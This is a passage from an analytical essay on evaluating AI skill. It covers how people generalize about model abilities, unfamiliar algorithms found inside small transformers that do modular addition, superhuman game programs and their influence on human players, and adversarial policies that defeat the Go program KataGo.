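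Unfamiliar patterns of error cause another problem when people decide what to use a model for. Nobody can try every question first, so people look at a few answers and guess where else the model will succeed. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this way of guessing the *human generalization function*. If a person sends question $x$ to model $m$ with probability $h(x \mid m)$, and $t(x,m)$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model's performance in use is

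$$\sum_x h(x \mid m)\, t(x, m).$$

A more capable model can therefore do worse in practice. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user may realise that the first is good only for arithmetic, use it only for that, and get right answers every time. The same user sees the second solve a multivariable calculus problem and assumes that it can also do the easier single-variable kind. If the user then sends it all three kinds of problem equally often, a third of the answers will be wrong.

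To study how people guess what a language model can do, Vafa and colleagues showed survey respondents a question and asked how likely a model was to answer it correctly. They then showed respondents whether a model had answered a different question correctly and asked if they wanted to change their estimate. The survey produced 18,972 examples, with questions from 79 tasks. For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, the changes were regular enough that BERT, a small language model, could predict them fairly well from the text of the two questions. People's guesses about models therefore follow regular patterns, as their misunderstandings are also supposed to.

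Those guesses were sometimes badly wrong. Respondents who saw Llama-2 (70B) calculate an economic quantity correctly became more confident that it could answer a basic arithmetic question, which it then got wrong. Others saw it keep track of which footballers had swapped positions and expected it to answer a nearly identical question, but it got that wrong too.

Vafa and colleagues then compared eight models by how well their right and wrong answers matched what people expected. When both kinds of mistaken expectation counted equally, GPT-4 matched best, with a score of 0.569. When users would rely on a model only if they were at least 99% sure it would answer correctly, GPT-4 came last, with 0.379, and the much smaller Alpaca came first, with 0.392. At that threshold, the score depends almost entirely on whether people doubted the model would get a question right when it in fact got it wrong.

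Vafa and colleagues present this as evidence that more capable models can do worse when mistakes have serious consequences. That is possible, but a gap of 0.013 is small for an estimate from 500 sampled pairs, and the people's expectations in this comparison came from BERT. At the 50% threshold, larger models generally did better, and the spread was much wider. All eight models are now old, and Vafa and colleagues note that people's expectations may change as they learn what models can do.

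In a smaller study in the same paper, Vafa and colleagues collected answers to chemistry and logic questions from 15 people and from models. Respondents then predicted further answers without knowing whether each solver was a person or a model. They predicted the people's answers more accurately than the models'. When respondents grew more confident about a person, that person was more often right, but this relationship was less clear for the models. The study covered only two kinds of question and a few solvers, but its results fit the idea that people judge an unknown solver as if it were a person.

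Kane holds that a test has to support the use someone makes of its score. If a hospital buys a model because of its exam results and lets doctors decide when to rely on it, part of the argument for that use is the assumption that the doctors will correctly guess where the model is weak. Human-like errors would make this assumption safer, even if the model reached its right answers by a method no doctor has used. The hospital could also find out which questions the model gets wrong and tell the doctors.

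## Is an unfamiliar but general algorithm the real skill?

Human-like errors make a model easier to rely on, but this matters little if the model rarely makes errors. Millière and Rathkopf (2026) argue in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* that a model that gives right answers across the target domain by a method no person uses still has the skill, and that denying this holds it to an unfair standard.

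### Mechanistic chauvinism

The philosophers Millière and Rathkopf use the term *mechanistic chauvinism* for the habit of treating any substantive difference from human strategy as evidence that a model's solution lacks generality, even if the model does as well as people or better. Their example is a model that has learned a general algorithm for addition, not just a large set of sums and answers, while people use a somewhat different algorithm. In their view, the difference doesn't show that the model can't add, because what matters is whether it has learned a "robust, generalizable strategy". It might even add better than people do. In an earlier preprint, they state the criterion more fully, tying competence to the "generality and flexibility" of a system's computations. They say that a model with a giant table of memorised sums can't add, because the table wouldn't help with new ones.

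The definition covers two attitudes. One is to conclude from an unfamiliar method that a model can't add, which is a mistake. The other is to want more tests before trusting the method, which is only being careful, because we know where column addition tends to go wrong and may not know this about the new method.

Millière and Rathkopf see the bias in the debate about grammar. Language models can match people's judgements about which sentences are acceptable, but many linguists in Chomsky's tradition argue that the models lack genuine syntactic competence because they are statistical systems trained to predict the next word. Millière and Rathkopf reply that growing evidence suggests models represent the hierarchical structure of sentences internally, though perhaps not through the computations that linguists' theories describe. If competence means having the architecture that linguists attribute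 to people, the models lack it by definition.

Whether this is a bias depends on what the linguists want to know. If they are studying the human language faculty, their construct is defined by the process people use, and excluding a language model is no more unfair than saying that the remainder solver can't do column addition. But it would be unfair to conclude from this that the model can't tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

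### Is human thinking the only yardstick?

Millière and Rathkopf accept that research has to start with human cognition, since people are the only undisputed example of thinking that uses language, and models learn from text that people wrote. But they treat human abilities as what the philosopher Ali Boyle calls "investigative kinds", which guide the search at the start without setting conditions that every thinking system must meet. A biologist who knew only birds might begin a study of flight by looking for feathers, but should not conclude that bats can't fly. As researchers learn more about the mechanisms inside models, they may develop a new list of abilities that fits machines better than it fits people.

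Millière and Rathkopf also want evidence to be able to settle whether a model has an ability. If the definition requires a brain, no experiment on a computer could count as evidence that it has the ability. They therefore set aside the hardware and look at Marr's two higher levels, which concern what a system computes and by what algorithm. Their argument is good against requiring a brain but much weaker against requiring a human-like algorithm, because researchers can find out whether a model adds column by column. Gilestro, in *The Mimicry Trap*, similarly asks for standards of intelligence that evidence could refute and that apply equally to brains and computers. A standard that requires a particular algorithm could meet both conditions. The better objection to such a standard is that people who can add already use several algorithms.

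Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, finds a related problem in the common criticism that deep neural networks lack "real" or "genuine" learning. He calls such adjectives "baldly honorific", because critics can tighten their meaning whenever a machine meets the old standard. Some critics counted learning as real only if the learner could use formal definitions to justify what it had learned, as in a mathematical proof. Buckner points out that this implies children don't really learn to walk or talk. He uses the word *anthropofabulation* for combining a human-centred definition with an inflated idea of how well people perform.

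Buckner still thinks comparisons between people and machines should look for relevant similarities. He lists several purposes for these comparisons, from explaining human thought to finding alternatives to human labour, and those two seem to require very different amounts of similarity. A psychologist who uses a network to explain how children add needs it to share much of the children's method, but a shop that uses it to add up bills does not.

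### Adding by rotation

The clearest known case of a model with an unfamiliar algorithm is a very small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with only one layer to add *modulo* 113. Modular addition works like a clock that returns to 0 after its last number, which here is 112. So 100 + 50 makes 37, because 150 is 37 more than 113. The network received the numbers as arbitrary symbols, so nothing in the symbols showed that 51 comes after 50.

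Nanda and colleagues examined the trained network and found that it turns numbers into rotations. The method is easiest to follow on an ordinary clock, where 10 + 3 makes 1. The number 10 becomes a rotation of 300° and the number 3 a rotation of 90°. The network represents each rotation by a cosine and a sine:

$$a \mapsto (\cos\alpha,\ \sin\alpha), \qquad \alpha = \frac{2\pi k a}{P},$$

where $P$ is how many numbers the clock has and $k$ is how many times the hand goes round as it counts through them all. (On an ordinary clock, $P$ is 12 and $k$ is 1.) If $\beta$ is the angle for the second number, $b$, the network then combines the two rotations with identities from school trigonometry:

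$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta,$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta.$$

For 10 + 3, the cosine and sine of 300° are 0.5 and −0.866, and those of 90° are 0 and 1. The identities give a cosine of 0.866 and a sine of 0.5, which belong to an angle of 30°, or one o'clock. Finally, the network scores every possible answer $c$, whose angle is $\gamma$, with a third identity:

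$$\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma) = \cos(\alpha+\beta)\cos\gamma + \sin(\alpha+\beta)\sin\gamma.$$

The right answer, 1, scores 1. Its neighbours, 12 and 2, score 0.866, and 7, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

If 113 numbers shared one such circle, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours about 0.998, so a tiny inaccuracy could produce a mistake. The network avoids this by adding up the scores from five circles, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A wrong answer that scores high on one circle scores low on others. If all five had equal weight, 37, the right answer to 100 + 50, would score 5, and its neighbour 38 would score about −2. The highest-scoring wrong answers, 21 and 53, would score about 2.6.

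People don't add numbers using five sets of sines and cosines, but they do add rotations when they use a clock face to work out that a three-hour meeting starting at ten will end at one. Whether even this method is human-like depends on how finely one describes it.

### Evidence from inside the network

Right answers can't show which algorithm a network uses, so Nanda and colleagues looked for the formulas inside it. The network represents the numbers almost entirely as waves at six frequencies, and its later parts make significant use of only five. Of its 512 artificial neurons, 433 closely follow a single frequency. The formula for the final scores accounts for 95% of their variation across all combinations of two inputs and a possible answer, more than 1.4 million in total.

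Nanda and colleagues then deleted parts of the network's scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the predictions clearly worse, while removing everything except the five reduced the network's error measure by 70%. These experiments are the strongest evidence because they show that the network depends on the proposed mechanism and on little else. They caution that the analysis took a lot of manual work, and that larger models use more and larger circuits for much harder tasks.

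### From memorising to generalising

There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them, or about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. It soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on the test pairs. After roughly 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the test pairs rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*.

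Inside the network, the change was more gradual:

| Passes through the training data | What happened inside the network | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorised the training pairs | Low |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | It built the rotation method and relied less on memory | Still low |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | It shed the memorised answers | Rose to nearly 100% |

The main cause seems to have been *weight decay*, a training rule that steadily shrinks the network's internal numbers, or weights. The rule favours the rotation method because it works with smaller weights than memorising answers does. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never switched from memorising to the rotation method.

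As with the memoriser, only a test on new pairs could have shown whether the network could add. But just before the final phase, even that test would have been misleading, because the network still failed on new pairs after it had formed its general method. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the memorised answers as "noise" that hampers the general algorithm.

### Wrong answers can also mislead

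Millière and Rathkopf use this network to illustrate a second bias, *auxiliary oversight*, which is overlooking the possibility that a model failed for reasons other than lacking the skill. Another mechanism may interfere, or the test may demand something besides the skill. For example, a model may fail when asked which of two sentences is better English, even though it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical one. The test may also leave the model too little room to work, like asking a student for mental arithmetic when she needs pen and paper. Millière and Rathkopf suggest that the extra demand of counting may also explain some failures on letter puzzles with permuted alphabets.

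One could object that the interfering memory is part of the network, so the network's competence is fragile at best. One reply is that the general mechanism exists and researchers can isolate it. This is fair if the question is what the network has learned. But a benchmark score normally supports decisions about the whole product, and a customer who received the network after 9,000 passes would find that it got most new sums wrong.

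Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should allow for the different limits of people and machines, as psychologists do when they compare adults with infants or animals. He calls such comparisons "species-fair". Researchers can give machines human limits, give people the limits of machines, or choose a suitable task for each. For instance, image-recognition networks confidently give labels such as "crossword puzzle" to some patterns that look like meaningless noise to people. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the labels available to the networks, people agreed with the networks more often than chance.

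Fair comparisons can also confirm a difference. In a study that Firestone describes, nine image-recognition networks performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. On one of these problems, people needed six examples, while the best network still failed after a million. Those networks are old, but the example shows that a fair comparison doesn't excuse every failure. Firestone also distinguishes whether a machine works like a person from whether it is intelligent. By the same reasoning, a fair comparison could find that the modular network works differently from people without showing that it can't add.

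### A second algorithm for the same task

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found two algorithms. The first, the *Clock*, is the rotation method. Combining rotations requires multiplication, which a transformer can do with attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in the input. When they held attention constant, the network learned the second algorithm, the *Pizza*.

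The Pizza method also places the numbers on a circle, but then finds the midpoint between the two inputs. On an ordinary clock, the midpoint between 10 and 3 lies in the direction of 15°, half the angle of 1 o'clock. The midpoint between 12 and 1 lies in the same direction, and the midpoint between 5 and 8 lies in the opposite direction. All pairs that add to 1 have their midpoints on a single line through the centre. The network therefore only has to identify which line the midpoint is on, or which pair of opposite pizza slices it falls in.

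This fails when the two numbers are opposite each other, because their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. On an ordinary clock, the method can't distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8. The formula for the score that Pizza gives to an answer, with the same angles as before, shows the problem:

$$\left|\cos\frac{\alpha-\beta}{2}\right| \cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma).$$

The second factor is the Clock score. The first factor shrinks towards zero as the two inputs approach opposite sides of the circle, so right and wrong answers get nearly the same score. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the Pizza network to one circle, it answered only 32.8% of sums correctly. With three circles it answered 91.4% correctly, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

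A single circle is therefore a shortcut, but several together can come close to a general algorithm. So finding a component that fails on some inputs doesn't show that the whole model relies on a shortcut, because other components may handle those inputs correctly.

How strongly a network favours the right answer depends on the distance between the two inputs if it uses the Pizza method, but mostly doesn't if it uses the Clock method. Zhong and colleagues measure this on a scale from 0, where distance explains all the variation, to 1, where it explains none. Their main Pizza network scored 0.17 and their main Clock network 0.85. The measure serves much the same purpose as response times do in studies of people.

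Zhong and colleagues describe Pizza as less intuitive than Clock, so perhaps Clock is the more human-like of the two. But if both networks answered every sum correctly, it would be strange to say that only one could add modulo 59. It is even debatable whether they use different algorithms. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), both can be described more abstractly as carrying out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, the result that lets the remainder solver work back to its total. Each group of neurons favours a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and the groups together pick out one.

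### General over which cases?

The network that adds modulo 113 seems to pass Millière and Rathkopf's test easily. Its task is finite, so researchers can check every case. But whether its method counts as general depends on the task that one has in mind:

| Target domain | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Sums modulo 113 of numbers from 0 to 112 | Nearly 100% |
| Ordinary sums of numbers from 0 to 112 | About 50% |
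| Ordinary sums of any whole numbers | The network has no symbol for numbers above 112 |

The network is the same in every row. It gets about half of the ordinary sums right because about half of the pairs add up to less than 113. The rotation method works for any modulus, but this network can use it only for 113. Asking whether a model has a "generalizable strategy" can confuse the method's generality with the model's, because a researcher may be able to extend a method to new cases when the model cannot.

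The preprint's lookup table example uses "general" in a different sense, to mean going beyond examples already seen. The modular network does this, because it learned from about 3,830 pairs and could then answer nearly 9,000 others. A complete table of 12,769 sums would not, but like Block's lookup machine, it would already contain every case. To exclude it, Millière and Rathkopf would have to rely on their other requirement, flexibility, which they don't spell out. It might mean that a small change adapts the method to a related task. For example, changing the sign of $\sin\beta$ in the identities turns addition into subtraction, while someone would have to rewrite the table or search it backwards. This difference doesn't affect how well either method adds modulo 113.

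If "general" meant being right in every case, nobody could add, because there are infinitely many whole numbers and no person or computer can add them all. We therefore allow for human limits. Someone who has an independent 1% chance of error in each column will get about 90% of ten-digit sums right, but only 60% of fifty-digit sums and 13% of two-hundred-digit sums. We still say that this person can add, because their method would work at any length and only their attention falls short. Firestone similarly explains people's trouble with long sentences by saying that they know the grammar but run out of memory.

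Testers should make the same allowance for a language model. If it adds twenty-digit numbers well and hundred-digit numbers badly, it may have a general method and make occasional slips, or it may have a method that stops working on longer numbers. More room to write out the steps should reduce slips. If the tester repeats the sums with the numbers in the other order, slips should tend to fall in different places, while a solver that checks only two columns for a carry will fail on the same sums each time. A tester who doesn't want to consider the method can instead limit the domain, for example to sums of up to fifteen digits for a bank.

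Sometimes one method is clearly more general than another, even if no one has named a target domain. The school adder gets every sum right that the rule-of-thumb solver does, and more. But if one solver handles long whole numbers and no decimals, while another handles short whole numbers and short decimals, neither is more general until someone says which sums matter. Even when one method is clearly more general, it may not be general *enough*. Millière and Rathkopf give a good reason to accept unfamiliar algorithms, but benchmark authors can't apply their criterion until they have said which cases the skill should cover, which is fairly easy for addition and much harder for "reasoning".

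## Do superhuman game programs show that unfamiliar strategies are real skill?

Games are a good way to test whether an unfamiliar way of playing can be real skill, because the rules determine which positions can arise and who has won. A chess player who wins with strange moves still gets the point. By contrast, it is hard to say which cases "reasoning" should cover.

### Deep Blue and the fruit flies

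In May 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½. It could examine about 200 million positions a second, and it scored them with rules that chess experts had helped to write. By contrast, the psychologist Adriaan de Groot found in the 1940s that even grandmasters consider only a few moves. William Chase and Herbert Simon later showed that a master who sees a position for five seconds can rebuild most of it from memory, but does no better than a beginner when the pieces are placed at random. Strong players seem to recognise familiar patterns and then check the few moves that come to mind.

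McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, noted that many people were rushing to assure the public that the machine was not actually intelligent. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019), a review of contests between people and game programs, describes a magazine article that dismissed Deep Blue's play in the first game as mere calculation but found creativity in the second. Deep Blue was calculating in both games, so the second presumably seemed creative just because it looked more human.

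The computer scientist John McCarthy made a better complaint in a draft, that chess programming had become more like a sport and a business than a science (McCarthy, 1989). The program Deep Thought had just beaten its first grandmaster, but with millions of times as much computation as the grandmaster used. McCarthy's Soviet colleague Alexander Kronrod had called chess the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is easy to breed. HiLobrow's *Chess Match (11)* (2010) quotes McCarthy's comparison with geneticists who organise fruit fly races and work on breeding faster flies. He did think that chess could teach researchers something. His 1997 review *AI as Sport*, quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki, praises Barbara Liskov's finding that chess books often explain an endgame by teaching readers to tell whether one position is an improvement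 on another, rather than by giving a procedure for winning.

McCarthy's complaint is about what researchers learn from a win, not about how well the winner plays. Deep Blue was good at chess, but its win was poor evidence of the other abilities people associate with a chess champion, because it didn't need most of them to win.

The match also showed that people can mistake an odd move for a deep one. According to the magazine Distillations, an illogical sacrifice by Deep Blue unsettled Kasparov, who wondered whether a person had interfered or the machine had shown something like human ingenuity. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's engineers, revealed much later that the move was a glitch.

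### Move 37

Go is a board game in which two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. In March 2016, the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, four games to one. Google DeepMind, which built AlphaGo, explains that the program searches ahead through possible moves, using one neural network to propose moves and another to predict the winner. The company first trained it on thousands of games between experts and then had it play against versions of itself.

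On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge. Conventional teaching held that a stone there would give the opponent too much territory underneath. Google's statement after the match, which History of Information reprints, gives the chance of a person playing this move as 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo estimated this chance from what it had learned about human play. Canaan and colleagues give about one in ten million, which looks like a mistake.

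A low probability doesn't make a move good. About 325 points on the board were empty, and a professional would almost never have played on most of them, usually with good reason. Humans also play improbable moves. Google gives the same probability for Lee's move 78, which won him the fourth game.

The judgement of professionals is better evidence. Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost to AlphaGo and then advised its developers, was puzzled by the move at first. A press report from the match says that after about ten seconds he saw how the stone worked with the 18 that AlphaGo had already played. He later wrote on Google Arts & Culture that no experienced player would have chosen the move and that AlphaGo's style had freed people from tradition. Lee said that the move changed his mind about whether AlphaGo was creative. Canaan and colleagues report that Pedro Domingos also called the move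 creative, while Jerry Kaplan credited clever programming. Both could still agree that AlphaGo played Go extremely well.

Still, these judgements came from people who knew that AlphaGo was winning, and it might have won the game without move 37. The match result shows that AlphaGo was strong, but not which of its unusual ideas made it strong. One way to find out is to see whether the ideas also work for other players.

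In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon, which learned by playing against itself, avoided a risky opening that experts favoured for certain rolls of the dice. Canaan and colleagues report that later computer analysis confirmed its choice, which is now standard.

### Human concepts in a self-taught program

AlphaGo started from human games, but its successor AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself, so it could have developed ideas that no chess player would recognise. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) tested whether it had.

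They took 100,000 positions from human games and calculated the value of a human concept in each, such as how safe the king is. Then they tried to predict these values from the activity inside AlphaZero's network, using a simple weighted sum that could draw on only a small part of each layer. If $c_i$ is the true value for position $i$, $\hat{c}_i$ the prediction and $\bar{c}$ the average value, the accuracy is

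$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (c_i - \hat{c}_i)^2}{\sum_i (c_i - \bar{c})^2}.$$

A perfect prediction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. McGrath and colleagues measured this score on 30,000 new positions, for each layer and at many points during a million training steps. As controls, they tried to predict the concepts directly from the board and to predict random numbers from the network.

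Many concepts became much easier to predict after about 32,000 training steps. One was the overall evaluation of a position by Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program. Its $r^2$ passed 0.75 by 64,000 steps. In a separate analysis, McGrath and colleagues predicted AlphaZero's own evaluations from the number of each type of piece on each side. By about 128,000 steps, the weights for pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens were close to the values beginners learn from books. King safety and mobility became important later than material. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik noticed a similar order when he compared games by successive versions of the program, before he had seen the other results.

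AlphaZero's choice of first moves developed differently from that of human players, however. Recorded games from before 1800 nearly all begin with the same move, and players later tried more alternatives. AlphaZero started with all 20 legal first moves equally likely and narrowed them down. McGrath and colleagues measure this variety as entropy, which can be converted into an equivalent number of equally popular moves. That number rose from about 1.3 to 3.7 for people by the end of the twentieth century, while for AlphaZero it fell from 20 to about 7 or 8.

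AlphaZero learned chess without human examples but came to value a rook much as people do, probably because both valuations reflect something true about the game. This complicates the idea that AlphaZero plays in an alien way. It may meet a loose requirement to use human concepts, even though it searches far more positions than a person. But McGrath and colleagues stress that their method finds correlations, so a concept may be predictable from the network's activity without AlphaZero using it to choose a move.

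### Lessons for grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for the opposite, concepts in AlphaZero that people lack. They started from positions in which two late versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines that it rejected. If $z_t^+$ is the network's activity at step $t$ of the chosen line and $z_t^-$ its activity at the same step of a rejected one, they looked for a direction $v$ that satisfies

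$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for every } t.$$

Under this condition, the chosen line always scores at least as high on the concept as the rejected one. For concepts that should stay low in a good plan, the inequality is reversed. Minimising $\|v\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the entries in $v$, keeps the concept simple.

Most directions found this way are useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. They first trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified a concept and checked whether it then chose better moves in new positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because AlphaZero's games didn't account for those concepts better than human games did. The second filter is a less convincing test of novelty because it compares the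 games using AlphaZero's own internal representation, which may simply describe its own kind of game in more detail.

Four grandmasters took part, including Kramnik and Dommaraju Gukesh. They solved puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop forward so that Black pushes a pawn to attack it, then retreats the bishop to a square it could have reached directly. The detour weakens the protection of Black's king, which makes a queen sacrifice possible a few moves later. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to the final square.

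Schut and colleagues report percentages, but with four puzzles for each concept they correspond to these numbers:

| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 on the first set to 24 on the second, after the lesson. This is encouraging, but the fourth grandmaster improved by only one puzzle, and nobody solved both sets without the lesson, so the second set may just have been easier. An answer also counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the study measures whether grandmasters can learn to choose moves as AlphaZero does. The evidence that this is a good way to choose moves is AlphaZero's record of winning.

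### Go players after AlphaGo

A much larger study looked at what professionals did in real games. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. Their results against one another couldn't show whether they had improved as a group, because every win is someone else's loss. So Shin and colleagues used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to score each move:

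$$\text{quality} = 100 - (\text{win rate after KataGo's move} - \text{win rate after the player's move}).$$

If KataGo gives its own choice a 55% chance of winning and the player's choice 52%, the move scores 97.

The quality of play changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. Players also left known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before the superhuman programs appeared, the move that first departed from all earlier games was on average about 0.61 points worse than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, it was only about 0.09 points worse.

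Shin and colleagues tested whether players had improved only by memorising the programs' moves. When they removed the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, the remaining moves had still improved. Moves 21 to 50 had also improved, though by then 99% of games no longer matched any earlier sequence of moves. So had the moves players made just after their opponent departed from KataGo's choice. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain all of the improvement. The results don't establish why players improved, and Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty was the cause.

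Another problem is that KataGo judged the professionals' moves, so their scores would rise if they had merely copied its preferences, even mistaken ones. KataGo is strong enough that its preferences are probably right in most positions, although people have since beaten it with adversarial play. The best explanation is still that the programs' unfamiliar strategies reflect something true about Go, because they helped players whose brains work nothing like the program, in positions that neither had seen before.

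However, a strategy can be real skill even if people can't learn it. Computers have worked out the result of every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, and some forced wins take more than 500 moves, though under the usual rules the game would be a draw long before that. Grandmasters can't explain many of those moves, but a player who follows them will still force checkmate.

### Is superhuman speed part of the skill?

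People who accept strange strategies may still object to how a program wins. In the video game StarCraft II, players build and command armies in real time, giving orders quickly with a mouse and keyboard. They see only part of the map at once, so they have to keep moving the view. DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat two professionals, known as TLO and MaNa, in private matches announced in January 2019. Canaan and colleagues report that in those matches it could see the whole map at once, apart from areas that the game hides from both players. For a later live match against MaNa, DeepMind made AlphaStar move the view as a person does. AlphaStar lost, though one match can't show that the change caused the defeat.

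Critics also objected to how well AlphaStar controlled many units at once. DeepMind replied that it averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than the professionals, but a program with a low average can still act very fast during a battle, and many of a person's clicks are wasted. Speed is part of StarCraft skill among people, since professionals train for it. But a battle that a program won by clicking faster is little evidence that it is good at strategy. If the matches are meant to measure strategy, speed is a source of what Messick called construct-irrelevant easiness. Later in 2019, DeepMind published a version that had to use the camera view and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. It ranked above 99.8% of rated players, which is much better evidence of strategic skill than the first matches.

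OpenAI's program for Dota 2, a team game, caused a similar dispute. The program received the health of every visible unit as a list of numbers, while people have to click on each unit to see its numbers. OpenAI gave the program a human-like reaction time of 200 milliseconds, but an observer still thought it interrupted spells in ways no person could.

Canaan and colleagues list seven ways a contest can be unfair. Players can differ in the information they receive, the actions they can take, experience, knowledge of the game, computing power, emotions such as fear, and common sense, which tends to favour people. They note that tournaments between people regulate the first two but treat most of the others as part of skill. People are praised for calculating further ahead than anyone else, but a machine that does so may seem to be cheating. They conclude that a completely fair contest would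 require a machine essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human, and that success in one game can't establish human-level intelligence.

That conclusion is right about intelligence, but testing skill at a game requires much less. Limits on the camera and on clicking restrict what a program receives and does, but not how it chooses its moves. Like METR's rule against cheating, these limits are part of specifying the task. A tester may not want them for some purposes. Canaan and colleagues mention the reply that AlphaStar's superhuman control of its units could be an advantage in solving real problems.

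### Skills without a winner

Some other skills have a measure of success that doesn't depend on what people find natural. A computer can check a formal proof, and a weather forecast turns out right or wrong. Results like these can show that an unfamiliar method works, much as they do in chess, at least for the cases that someone has tested. The argument from games doesn't apply to constructs defined by the process a person uses, such as mental arithmetic.

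The argument from game programs is also much weaker for skills that are defined by their outcome but have no agreed measure, such as summarising a novel or giving moral advice. Benchmarks for these skills often rely on experts to write the answers or judge them. If a Go benchmark had asked for the move that an expert would play, AlphaGo would have lost a mark for move 37. Telling the experts to reward surprising answers wouldn't help much, because they might also reward errors like Deep Blue's glitch.

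Teaching the unfamiliar method to people doesn't solve this problem. Schut and colleagues could mark the grandmasters' answers because AlphaZero wins at chess, and Shin and colleagues could score professional moves because KataGo wins at Go. If a model taught critics a new way to read novels, they might all adopt it and agree with one another more, but that wouldn't show whether they had become better readers.

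## What do simple tricks that beat superhuman programs show?

A program's wins show only that it is strong against the kind of opponent it has beaten. KataGo, the Go program that Shin and colleagues used to score professional moves, is far stronger than any person in ordinary play. Yet a small program that loses to novices can beat KataGo almost every time.

### An opponent trained to beat one program

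In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for an *adversarial exploit*, an input or line of play, found by search, that makes an otherwise strong system fail. They chose KataGo because it was the strongest publicly available Go program. Like AlphaGo, it combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves. Researchers measure this search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman above 128 visits. At 512 visits, they put its Elo rating at about 4,500, while the best human player's was 3,845.

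KataGo had learned from about 57 million games against itself. Wang and colleagues trained a small new network against a frozen copy of KataGo, which couldn't learn from its defeats. They started with an early, weak version of KataGo that used no search. Whenever the new network won often enough, they switched to a later version or let KataGo search more. The new network learned only from its own moves, because it was meant to beat KataGo, not imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. During a game it could only place a stone or pass, like any other player.

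The first attacker won on something close to a technicality, by getting KataGo to pass while the attacker's stones were still in KataGo's territory. Two passes in a row end a game of Go, and under the rules KataGo used, a player gets no points for territory that still contains enemy stones, even stones that human players would agree to remove. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, but a little search stopped it, and so did a simple rule about when KataGo may pass. Wang and colleagues added that rule and trained a second attacker, which exploited a much more serious weakness.

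### A ring of stones

In Go, stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its *liberties*, and the opponent captures the group by filling the last of them. A group is alive if the opponent can't capture it against correct play.

In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, the attacker begins so badly that KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. At move 20 the attacker starts a small group that looks lost. KataGo surrounds this group with stones that eventually form a ring. Over more than 100 moves, the attacker surrounds the ring from outside. Until move 189 KataGo could still save the ring with moves that someone who had played for a few months might find. It doesn't, and the attacker captures the ring and wins. In games like this, KataGo often estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until just before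 the capture.

More search helps KataGo, but not enough:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

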